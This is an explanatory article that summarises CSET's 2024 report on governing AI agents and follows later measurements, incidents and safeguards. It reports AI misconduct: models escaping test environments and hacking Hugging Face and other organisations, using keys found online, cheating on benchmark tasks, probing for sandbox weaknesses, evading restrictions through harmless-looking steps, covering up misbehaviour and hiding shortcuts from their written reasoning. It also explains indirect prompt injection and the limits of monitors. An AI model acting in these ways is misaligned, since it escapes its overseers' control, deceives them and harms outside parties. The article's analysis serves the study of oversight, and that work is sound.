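# CSET's 2024 report on governing AI agents, "Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World"

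## What the report is and what it means by an AI agent

*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, by Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, is a report on governing AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in October 2024. It grew out of a workshop that CSET held that May for people from industry, academia, government and civil society. At the time, most users knew large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as chatbots. In the same month as the workshop, Microsoft promised tools that would act with less human intervention, and Google previewed an agent that could return a pair of shoes by finding the emailed receipt, filling in the form and scheduling a pickup.

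Five CSET researchers organised the workshop: Helen Toner, John Bansemer, Kyle Crichton, Matt Burtell and Thomas Woodside. They wrote the report with thirteen others. Several are legal scholars, including Rebecca Crootof of the University of Richmond and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. Among the other authors, Iason Gabriel worked at Google DeepMind, Kathleen Fisher ran an office at the US defence research agency DARPA, and Chris Painter headed policy at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

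The report synthesizes a discussion. It surveys technical and legal safeguards, which it calls "guardrails", without ranking them, and Toner and colleagues offer their treatment of the technical ones as a starting point for others. They recommend little outright, but their summary names three steps that "could" be valuable for now: better measurement of what agents can do and how they affect the world, more thought about how one technical safeguard can serve several purposes, and legal analysis of where existing doctrines need adjustment.

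### Four characteristics

Researchers have no agreed test for when a system counts as an agent, and the workshop did not try to supply one. Toner and colleagues treat being "agentic" as a matter of degree, with four characteristics that a system can have more or less of:

- **Goal complexity.** A more agentic system pursues complex, longer-term goals, or several different ones. A less agentic system carries out single, explicitly defined tasks.
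- **Environment complexity.** A more agentic system works effectively in open-ended settings, where many states and actions are possible and the next event is hard to model.
- **Independent planning and adaptation.** A more agentic system makes its own plan and changes it as circumstances change. A less agentic one follows steps that somebody wrote in advance.
- **Direct action.** A more agentic system acts on its surroundings, physical or virtual. A less agentic one gives a person information or advice to act on.

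The report illustrates the scale with three series of systems, one each for games, hacking and corporate work. The hacking series starts with a chatbot that advises a human hacker. Next is a system that wins a "Capture the Flag" contest, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable computers. The last system plans and carries out a real intrusion from a single high-level instruction. Toner and colleagues rate the last system high on all four characteristics, the contest winner lower on goals, environment and direct action, and the chatbot low on direct action. The other entries below apply the report's definitions.

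| System | Goal complexity | Environment complexity | Planning and adaptation | Direct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advising a hacker | Low: one request at a time | Low: a conversation | Low: the user picks and adjusts the plan | Low: only the user acts |
| Winner of a staged contest | Medium: a planted target | Medium: a simplified network | High: finds its own way in | Medium: acts, but only inside the contest |
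| System that carries out a real intrusion | High | High | High | High |

A graded definition avoids disputes over borderline cases and suits products that gain abilities gradually through updates. However, it is hard to use in a rule. A statute that applies to "AI agents" must specify which systems it covers, and the four scales have no units or weights for deciding whether a system that scores high on one and low on another qualifies. The first three characteristics depend largely on how capable the system is, while direct action depends on what its builder connects it to. An online connection can be enough to affect the physical world, since an agent that manages a shop's stock can order goods or hire people through a website.

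### From language model to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Scaffolding, the software around the model, turns that text into actions. In 2023 open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI showed that a fairly simple program could do this. It works in a loop:

1. A user states a goal, for instance to reserve a certain book at a certain library.
2. The scaffolding writes a prompt for the model that contains the goal and the available tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.
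3. The model replies with text that describes the next action, perhaps a search of the library's catalogue.
4. The scaffolding converts the reply into a command and carries it out.
5. The scaffolding puts the result, here the page of search results, into the next prompt, and the loop returns to the third step.

The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when the agent gets stuck. In 2023, agents got stuck far more often than they finished, according to Toner and colleagues. Developers still had reasons to build agents on language models, though nobody had designed the models to act. The models contained a great deal of information about the world, followed instructions in ordinary language, could draft plans for open-ended goals, and could handle everyday computer tools such as email and web pages.

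The library errand took place at the workshop, where participants asked a commercially built agent to reserve a particular book at one of the public library branches in Washington, D.C. The agent got both the book and the branch wrong. In trials before the workshop, it had once picked the correct book but sent it to the wrong branch, and had once completed the errand correctly.

Toner and colleagues explain such failures by the number of steps, since an agent that can fail at each step has more chances to fail on a longer task. In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right has about a 36% chance of completing a twenty-step task (0.95²⁰). If the chance at each step is 99%, the chance of completing the task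 is about 82%.

The same formula also gives reason for optimism, because reducing the error rate lengthens the feasible task in proportion. The chance of success falls to one half after about 14 steps if each step succeeds 95% of the time, after 69 steps at 99%, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that looks modest at each step can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks.

Error correction breaks the model's assumptions, because a slip no longer ends the task and what happens at one step depends on what happened at the step before. Suppose an agent detects four out of five of its slips and may then retry the step once. A step that works 95% of the time on the first attempt now works 98.8% of the time, and the probability of completing the twenty-step task rises from 0.36 to 0.79. Dependence between steps can also hurt, since an agent that misreads the name of the branch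 at the start may perform every later step correctly and still reserve the book in the wrong place. Checking also cannot undo a payment or an email already sent. The report mentions research on agents that identify and correct their own errors as one route to longer tasks.

### How far agents have come since 2024

Two kinds of measurement show how far this pessimism still holds, and they support different conclusions. The first is the length of the tasks that agents complete, which METR measures with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon by how long the tasks take people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which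 the curve gives a 50% success rate. It indicates how difficult the work is, and an agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person does.

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released two months before the workshop, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. METR's newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent that had trouble with a library reservation was far less capable than these models.

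The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours.

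METR's older test set had meanwhile run short of long tasks. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same page gives METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success, and METR regarded neither number as robust. The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks, where they had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

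This split fits the workshop participants' expectation that agents would advance first in areas such as software engineering, where a developer can quickly check whether the agent did well and train it on the result. Ordinary work offers fewer such checks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with company data on real use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

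A 50% horizon also doesn't predict whether an agent will succeed on a particular task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If each attempt were a coin toss, an agent would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64. Failures evidently cluster in certain tasks, which the simple *pⁿ* model does not predict.

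The second line of measurement concerns reliability, where progress has been slower. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. (The other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors.) Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. From the results they computed twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

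Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs on a task scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the user knows what to expect. Three successes in five score 0.04. The workshop's library agent, with one full success in three tries, would score 0.11.

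Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. Newer models did state their confidence more accurately and broke the rules of the customer-service test much less often. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and it predates the models of autumn 2026, so it cannot establish how reliable the newest agents are. It does show that accuracy rose considerably faster than reliability over those two years. In 2024 Toner and colleagues judged agents "not particularly useful" and wide adoption unlikely without further advances. Those advances have come, most clearly on work that a computer can check, but the variation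 that the library test revealed has been harder to reduce.

### Risks, objectives and layers

The report lists seven risks, some arising from unreliable agents and others from capable ones. The first is accidents, since developers cannot fully explain or guarantee the behaviour of the underlying models, and every connection to another system adds a place for failure. The second is misuse, because an agent can automate a scam or a cyberattack that used to need skilled people. The third is deciding who is responsible when an agent causes harm. The fourth is data governance and privacy, because a personal assistant works better the more it stores about its user. The fifth is loss of skills and dependency, which leave users open to manipulation by the company behind the agent. The sixth is that agents might collude, for example by fixing prices in ways that people cannot easily observe. The seventh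 is to jobs, as cheap agent labour takes over tasks that people now do. Toner and colleagues call the list illustrative and see most of these risks as continuations of problems that other AI systems already pose. Progress since 2024 has made the risks that depend on a competent agent more pressing.

The report sets five governance objectives in response to these risks, again without claiming a complete framework. One is supporting innovation, and another is visibility, which means information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Control is the ability to keep an agent's actions safe and appropriate, and trustworthiness is the expectation that the agent will act as its user intends. Security and privacy, a single objective in the report, means protecting the agent from hijacking and the user's data from theft or misuse. These objectives can conflict. For example, a record that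 lets an investigator reconstruct what an agent did also exposes what its user was doing.

Technical safeguards can sit at three layers. The model layer is the language model itself. The system layer is the product around it, including the scaffolding, the limits on what the agent may do and the records it keeps. The ecosystem layer is the outside services the agent uses, such as payment networks and social media platforms. The workshop concentrated on the last two because researchers had already given the model layer much attention, and safeguards there seemed to make bad behaviour rarer without ruling out any particular action. The ecosystem layer interested the participants because the companies that build agents do not control most of it. In the library errand, the developer can make the agent ask its user to confirm the branch, but the library decides whether to accept reservations from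 agents.

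## Measuring agents and making their activity visible

### Why testing the model is not enough

Many tests of AI systems examine a language model by itself, by scoring its answers to questions. Toner and colleagues consider this insufficient for agents, whose behaviour also depends on their scaffolding, their tools and the systems they interact with. A model can answer every question about library catalogues correctly and still reserve the wrong book when using a real catalogue. They argue that without test environments that include such systems, people will discover what agents can do mainly from their actions in the real world, where failures are not contained.

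Researchers were already arguing about model-only tests for chatbots, and the CSET report cites both sides. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety depends on the context in which someone uses a model, which the model usually lacks. In one of their examples, an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link is either harmless or phishing, depending on the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To prevent phishing at the model layer, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where the harm would occur, for instance in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Their claim is mostly about misuse, and they allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

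O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the model layer and others at the system layer or in the setting where people use the product, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and co-wrote the CSET report. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither wants to abandon work on models and they differ mostly on how much to expect from it.

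Agents complicate both positions. An agent that writes the email, builds the page behind the link and collects the passwords has much of the context that a model writing a single email lacks, so its model could better judge whether to refuse. A criminal can get around this by giving each step to a separate agent. A model's surroundings also affect the risk of accidents more with agents than with chatbots. A model that is harmless when it can only read a mailbox may be dangerous when it can also delete messages.

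### Five kinds of data about agents in use

Even a realistic test cannot show how many people use agents or how agents affect the economy. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data on agents' wider impact, much as environmental agencies monitor pollution as well as requiring factories to measure their own discharges. Their five examples are effects on jobs, adoption rates, agents' share of web traffic, usage figures from developers, and AI companies' own use of agents in research.

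Data on jobs depend heavily on what employers choose to report. In 2025 New York State began asking employers, on the form they file to announce mass layoffs, whether automation or AI contributed. A firm that stops hiring because agents do the work doesn't file this form. Forecasts are easier to find than measurements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030. McKinsey based the estimate on how much of the work in each sector looked automatable, so it doesn't measure jobs already lost.

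Surveys are the main source of data on adoption. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. That category covers both a company that runs its customer service on agents and one where a single team has tried a demonstration. Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

Agents' share of web traffic is hard to measure because agents can look like people, a problem Toner and colleagues anticipated. The network company Cloudflare publishes counts of requests from AI bots it can recognise. These counts include crawlers that gather training data, which are barely agents, and can miss agents that work inside a user's own browser, so a published share could be too high or too low.

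Developers know much more about usage, and some publish part of what they know. Anthropic's Economic Index, started in 2025, sorts anonymised conversations with its model Claude by type of work. OpenAI and Google have released the data on real task lengths that Naam compared with METR's time horizons. These releases are close to the aggregated, anonymised reporting that the CSET report describes. But each company decides what to release and how to define a task, so the figures are hard to combine.

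### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies' use of agents in their own research is the measure outsiders are least able to observe. Toner and colleagues included it because many see automated AI research as an especially disruptive use of agents. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

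METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The doubling is uncertain, since the factor ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. The 80% figure is even less certain because it depends on a judgement about how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

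Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the results for internal models rule this out.

METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this because the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks.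 Full publication would still have left some questions open, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show what redaction can hide. The public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true factor could plausibly be higher than its estimate, but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. That is practically the same as 2, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic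 risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Identifiers

Aggregate data does not show a website which of its visitors are agents, or an investigator which agent caused some damage. Toner and colleagues discuss identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get this information. They regard visibility as a precondition for managing many other risks, since without it nobody can establish what went wrong or who was responsible.

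An agent identifier can be as simple as a notice that the other party is an AI. A more elaborate version gives each agent a unique code linked to documents about the agent's maker, operator, abilities and purpose. The service the agent visits receives the code, and the designers of the scheme decide who may look up the operator.

Giving each agent a unique code requires deciding what counts as one agent. Suppose an assistant starts ten copies of itself to compare prices at ten shops. If all ten share a code, nobody can use it to identify which copy made a mistaken purchase, but if each copy has its own code that expires after a minute, the shops learn little about their customer. Identifiers also depend on honest operators, because a fraudster can leave the code out or copy somebody else's.

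Few agents offer even the simple notice. Staufer and colleagues chose the agents in their index from 95 candidates, which they found by searching with language models. To qualify, an agent had to work towards complex goals with little supervision, act directly through tools and handle many kinds of task. It also had to be publicly available and either attract substantial public interest or come from an important developer. Thirty agents met the criteria at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for business processes. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources and correspondence with developers, but they did not test how the agents behave.

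By default, most of the 30 agents do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 17% of all fields. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. These counts measure disclosure, and a developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. But every company had four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem co-wrote both the CSET report and the index, so the index is not entirely independent support for the report's concerns, although anyone can check its entries online.

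### Who sets the standard for identification

Toner and colleagues forecast that, without regulation, the services agents use would shape identification standards by setting conditions for access. If banks and shops admit only agents that identify themselves, developers have a strong reason to make their agents do so. The forecast assumes that services can keep out agents that don't identify themselves, and Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity has tested that assumption.

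Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for a user. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, that kept the agent out of Amazon accounts. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The federal hacking statute punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person and treated the agent as a tool.

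The decision rests on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The court added that a ban would limit consumer choice and the development of a young technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

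Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeals judges had ruled only on the temporary order and sent the case back to the district court.

Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, but it can no longer count on the hacking statutes to enforce those rules against agents that run on a shopper's own device. The result might be different for an agent that logs in from its developer's servers, since the judges relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never log in. The forecast was therefore only partly right. Services can ask for identification, but their power to insist on it depends on where the agent runs and whether they can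 recognise it.

The US standards agency NIST has begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A common standard would let services ask agents for a recognized label, but would not by itself require any agent to carry one.

### Real-time monitoring and activity logs

Monitoring software follows an agent's actions in real time and intervenes or raises an alarm when it detects certain events. Toner and colleagues mention breaches of a usage policy, payments above a set amount and unusually heavy use of computing power. The monitor's operator, typically the company that runs the agent, sees the alerts. Because agents act quickly and in large numbers, the monitoring has to be automatic. It may also use AI, which makes the system more complex and opaque.

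False alarms are a basic problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At one minute per alert, staff need about 168 hours to review a day's alerts. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce that work but let more harmful actions through.

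Agents can also interfere with the evidence of what they did. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. If an agent can edit the records its monitor relies on, the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

An activity log is a stored record of what an agent did, used for audits and for investigations after something has gone wrong. It cannot stop an action, but it gives investigators more information. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in cases of misuse, hundreds of requests from one account can reveal a purpose that no single request does, and an attack that has already happened can serve as evidence of intent. Logs may also become evidence in court.

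Either the company that runs the agent or the services it uses can keep the log, but each has only some of the information. In Comet's case, Amazon can record a purchase but may be unable to tell that an agent chose the item. Perplexity can record the instructions its servers sent, but it sees the shop only through screenshots. An investigator who wants to know why a shopper received the wrong item may need both records. Who gets access to such data, and under what circumstances, is a question that Toner and colleagues consider crucial but leave to further work.

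### The conflict with privacy

The screenshots that help explain Comet's mistakes can also reveal what a person buys and where they live. An assistant that handles email, medical appointments and bank accounts would leave a more intimate record. Its provider might use that record for other purposes, a hacker might steal it, and the police might demand it. Unique identifiers also increase the privacy risk, because two services that receive the same identifier can combine their data about the user.

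Toner and colleagues reply that the loss of privacy depends on how a measure works, and draw a comparison with how online platforms search for known images of child sexual abuse. A platform computes a hash of each photo, a short string of characters derived from the file, and compares it with a database of hashes of known illegal images. Nobody has to look at the photos, but the platform needs access to unencrypted versions of them.

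Hash matching carries over to agents only in part. It works because the illegal image is already known. A monitor could similarly check the web addresses an agent visits against a list of known scam sites without storing the rest of its activity. But many harmful actions match nothing on a list. A transfer of $5,000 may be rent or the proceeds of fraud, and a monitor needs information about the surrounding events to tell which.

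Another approach is for one organisation to verify who is behind an agent's identifier without seeing what the agent does, while the services it uses see its actions but not the name. China's national online identity service, governed by rules in force since July 2025, follows this principle for people. A state platform checks a person's documents and issues a code without readable personal details, which participating websites can accept in place of a name. A similar scheme for agents would let a shop reject or report an agent without learning who its user is. This design protects users from companies better than from the state, which can link a code to a person and may be able to demand the website's records. Limiting the state as well would require an independent issuer and legal conditions for linking users' identities to their agents' activity.

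### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Identifiers and access conditions mainly concern agents that customers use. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally on cybersecurity problems, one of them unreleased, got out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took thousands of actions there over several days. Toner (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the public knows of this only because both companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy on the risks of advanced models would have required them to inform the public or even a government agency.

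The CSET report recommends testing agents in realistic environments. Such tests are meant to reveal dangerous behaviour before it can hurt anyone, but in this case the test itself harmed an outside company. An identifier would have helped little, since an agent that breaks into a system need not present one. Records matter more in such a case. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which an outside evaluator can do only if someone has recorded them.

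Toner, who now heads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, concludes that oversight must cover how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally. US policy in 2026 focused on testing models before public release, but a company may already have used a model extensively by then. She proposes first running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each company. For the longer term, she points to banking, where teams of regulators work inside the largest banks, and to industries that must report incidents. Quarterly tests would show what a model can do, but an incident like this one could still happen between tests and remain secret.

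Incident reporting addresses that gap, and LawAI has called for making it mandatory. In September, Chris Painter, who co-wrote the CSET report and is now METR's president, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the incident and ways to anticipate future ones.

The legal scholar Kate Klonick argues that public hype about the event misleads regulators. Toner's own article calls the event a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and executed. Klonick's objection is compatible with mandatory reports and may even support them. Officials who rely on company announcements and press commentary have few ways to check a dramatic account. A report with fixed contents, such as the agent's instructions, its permissions, the systems it reached and how long people took to notice, would give them a more sober account. Lawmakers would still have to decide which events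 count. An agent that enters another company's servers is an easy case, but one that a monitor stops just before it gets there is harder to classify, and other developers may learn just as much from it.

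## Technical safeguards for control, trust and security

The shoe-return agent that Google previewed in May 2024 handles only the receipt, the form and the pickup, but it still needs most of the safeguards that Toner and colleagues list under control, trustworthiness, and security and privacy. Following one return from start to finish shows where each safeguard acts and how it can fail.

### Testing before release

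Before anyone uses the agent, its developer can follow secure coding practices, such as protecting the machines it runs on, monitoring them and installing updates. These are standard for all software, but a persistent agent may find flaws that earlier systems never reached. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, where earlier models had given up, searched for an hour until it found a weakness in its restricted environment.

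Integration testing means running the agent together with the tools it will use. The developer could build an imitation mailbox, shop and courier, and check that the agent returns the right shoes on the right day. Some errors appear only in such a test. For example, the agent may write 4 May as 4/5, which the courier's system reads as 5 April.

An agent tested in an imitation shop won't encounter the oddities of real ones, but a test that uses real services can harm outsiders. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

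No test matches real use exactly, so OpenAI combines tests with limited, monitored use. Its staff found failures that the tests had missed, paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. They then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

### Permission to act

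The user now asks the agent to return the shoes. Both the agent and the shop need access control. The agent has to check that the instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, and the shop has to check that the agent is what it claims to be, acts for this customer and is authorized to make a return.

The simplest way for an agent to return a user's shoes to a shop is to log in with the user's password. The agent can then do anything the user can, including buying more shoes or changing the delivery address. Toner and colleagues suggest that agents could use more secure methods based on public key infrastructure. The agent signs its request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key and a certificate from a trusted issuer. The certificate could state that this agent may return this one order before midnight. People often find keys and certificates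 hard to use, but software can handle them easily.

A valid key does not prove that its holder obtained it properly. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys they found online to access Census Bureau data. An internal OpenAI model also published a researcher's access token in a public code repository. Keys that cover one task and expire quickly would limit the damage in both cases.

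### Reading the mailbox

To find the receipt, the shoe-return agent has to read email that other people wrote. Its language model receives both the user's request and the emails as text, and it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a message, web page or document that the agent is likely to read. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. An agent hijacked this way might forward private messages or send the refund to a stranger. Access control does little to stop this, because the agent still has valid permissions.

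An agent can also follow the wrong instructions when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI told a model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's chat service. But the model followed the benchmark's instructions for participants and posted them on the website GitHub.

Toner and colleagues propose that an agent check any outside instruction with its user before acting on it. This works only if the agent recognises the text as an outside instruction. They also propose adversarial testing, which exposes the agent to hostile input like that it might receive from its user, its surroundings or other parties. Such tests cover only the attacks that testers think of, and a real attacker can try many times. If each hostile email has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred will succeed. The developer should therefore also limit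 what a hijacked agent can do. For example, an agent that can open messages from only one shop and cannot send email could leak little information.

Data minimisation limits the damage further. The agent could keep the order number and discard everything else it read. Some providers offer business customers a service that retains no prompts or replies, and others store data mainly on the user's device. But an agent that retains nothing has to ask again for the user's address and preferred pickup times, and it leaves investigators less of a record.

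Encryption protects the stored data from a thief who copies it. Toner and colleagues would also encrypt sensitive parts of the agent, such as its model's numerical weights. But the agent needs readable text to find the receipt, so ordinary encryption cannot protect the data while the agent is using it. For sensitive processing, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. These do not prevent hijacking either, because the hostile email enters the protected area along with the real receipt.

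### Filling in the form

Before the agent submits the form, it can ask the user to approve it. Toner and colleagues say such a review is effective only if the information is timely, understandable and actionable, and the reviewer has the power to intervene. The user therefore needs to see the shoes, the refund amount and the pickup address before the form goes out, and be able to correct or cancel each of them. A notice sent afterwards is too late, a page of computer code is no use to most people, and a screen whose only button is "OK" gives the user no choice.

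Someone who approves each action separately can miss a harmful sequence. Opening a link, copying an address and submitting a form all look harmless, but together they may send the user's address to a fake shop. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in its long-running model, which got around a restriction through steps that could each look acceptable. The company added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The user may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

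Reviewers also depend on explainability, which means that the agent shows what it did and why in a way people can understand. Suppose an agent is filling in a return form for a pair of shoes, and the form asks whether anyone has worn them. The agent doesn't know, but it ticks "no" so that the shop will accept the return. If it reports only that it completed the form, the user has no reason to check that answer.

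Google found that training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. One accidental run does not show how often other models leave things out, but it gives developers a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google cites it as an example of why it avoids doing so.

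### Booking the pickup

Some of the agent's actions are easier to undo than others. The table gives plausible conditions for a shoe return.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What remains if the agent stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the receipt | Nothing to undo | Perhaps a copy of the email on the provider's servers |
| Submitting the form | Usually, by cancelling the return | An open return with a deadline |
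| Booking the pickup | Until the courier sets out | A courier on the way and perhaps a fee |
| Handing over the shoes | Only if the shop sends them back | A refund still to come |

Toner and colleagues recommend an "undo" function wherever possible. They would also like agents to foresee which actions are irreversible and request human review of them. An agent can get this wrong, for instance by assuming that every courier allows free cancellation. In January 2026, NIST was still collecting basic information on the subject, asking in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* how far developers had implemented methods for undoing agents' unwanted actions.

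The table also shows why stopping an agent mid-task can cause harm. If the user stops the agent after it has submitted the form, the shop expects shoes that no courier will collect, and the user may miss the deadline for a refund. Toner and colleagues therefore describe interruptibility as more than an off switch, since an agent may need to return to an earlier state, enter a safe default mode or ask the user what to do, depending on the situation. The shoe-return agent could cancel the open return before it stops, or give the user a list of what remains to be done. But a hijacked agent should stop immediately, because its clean-up steps may be part of the attack.

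### OpenAI's system for halting jobs

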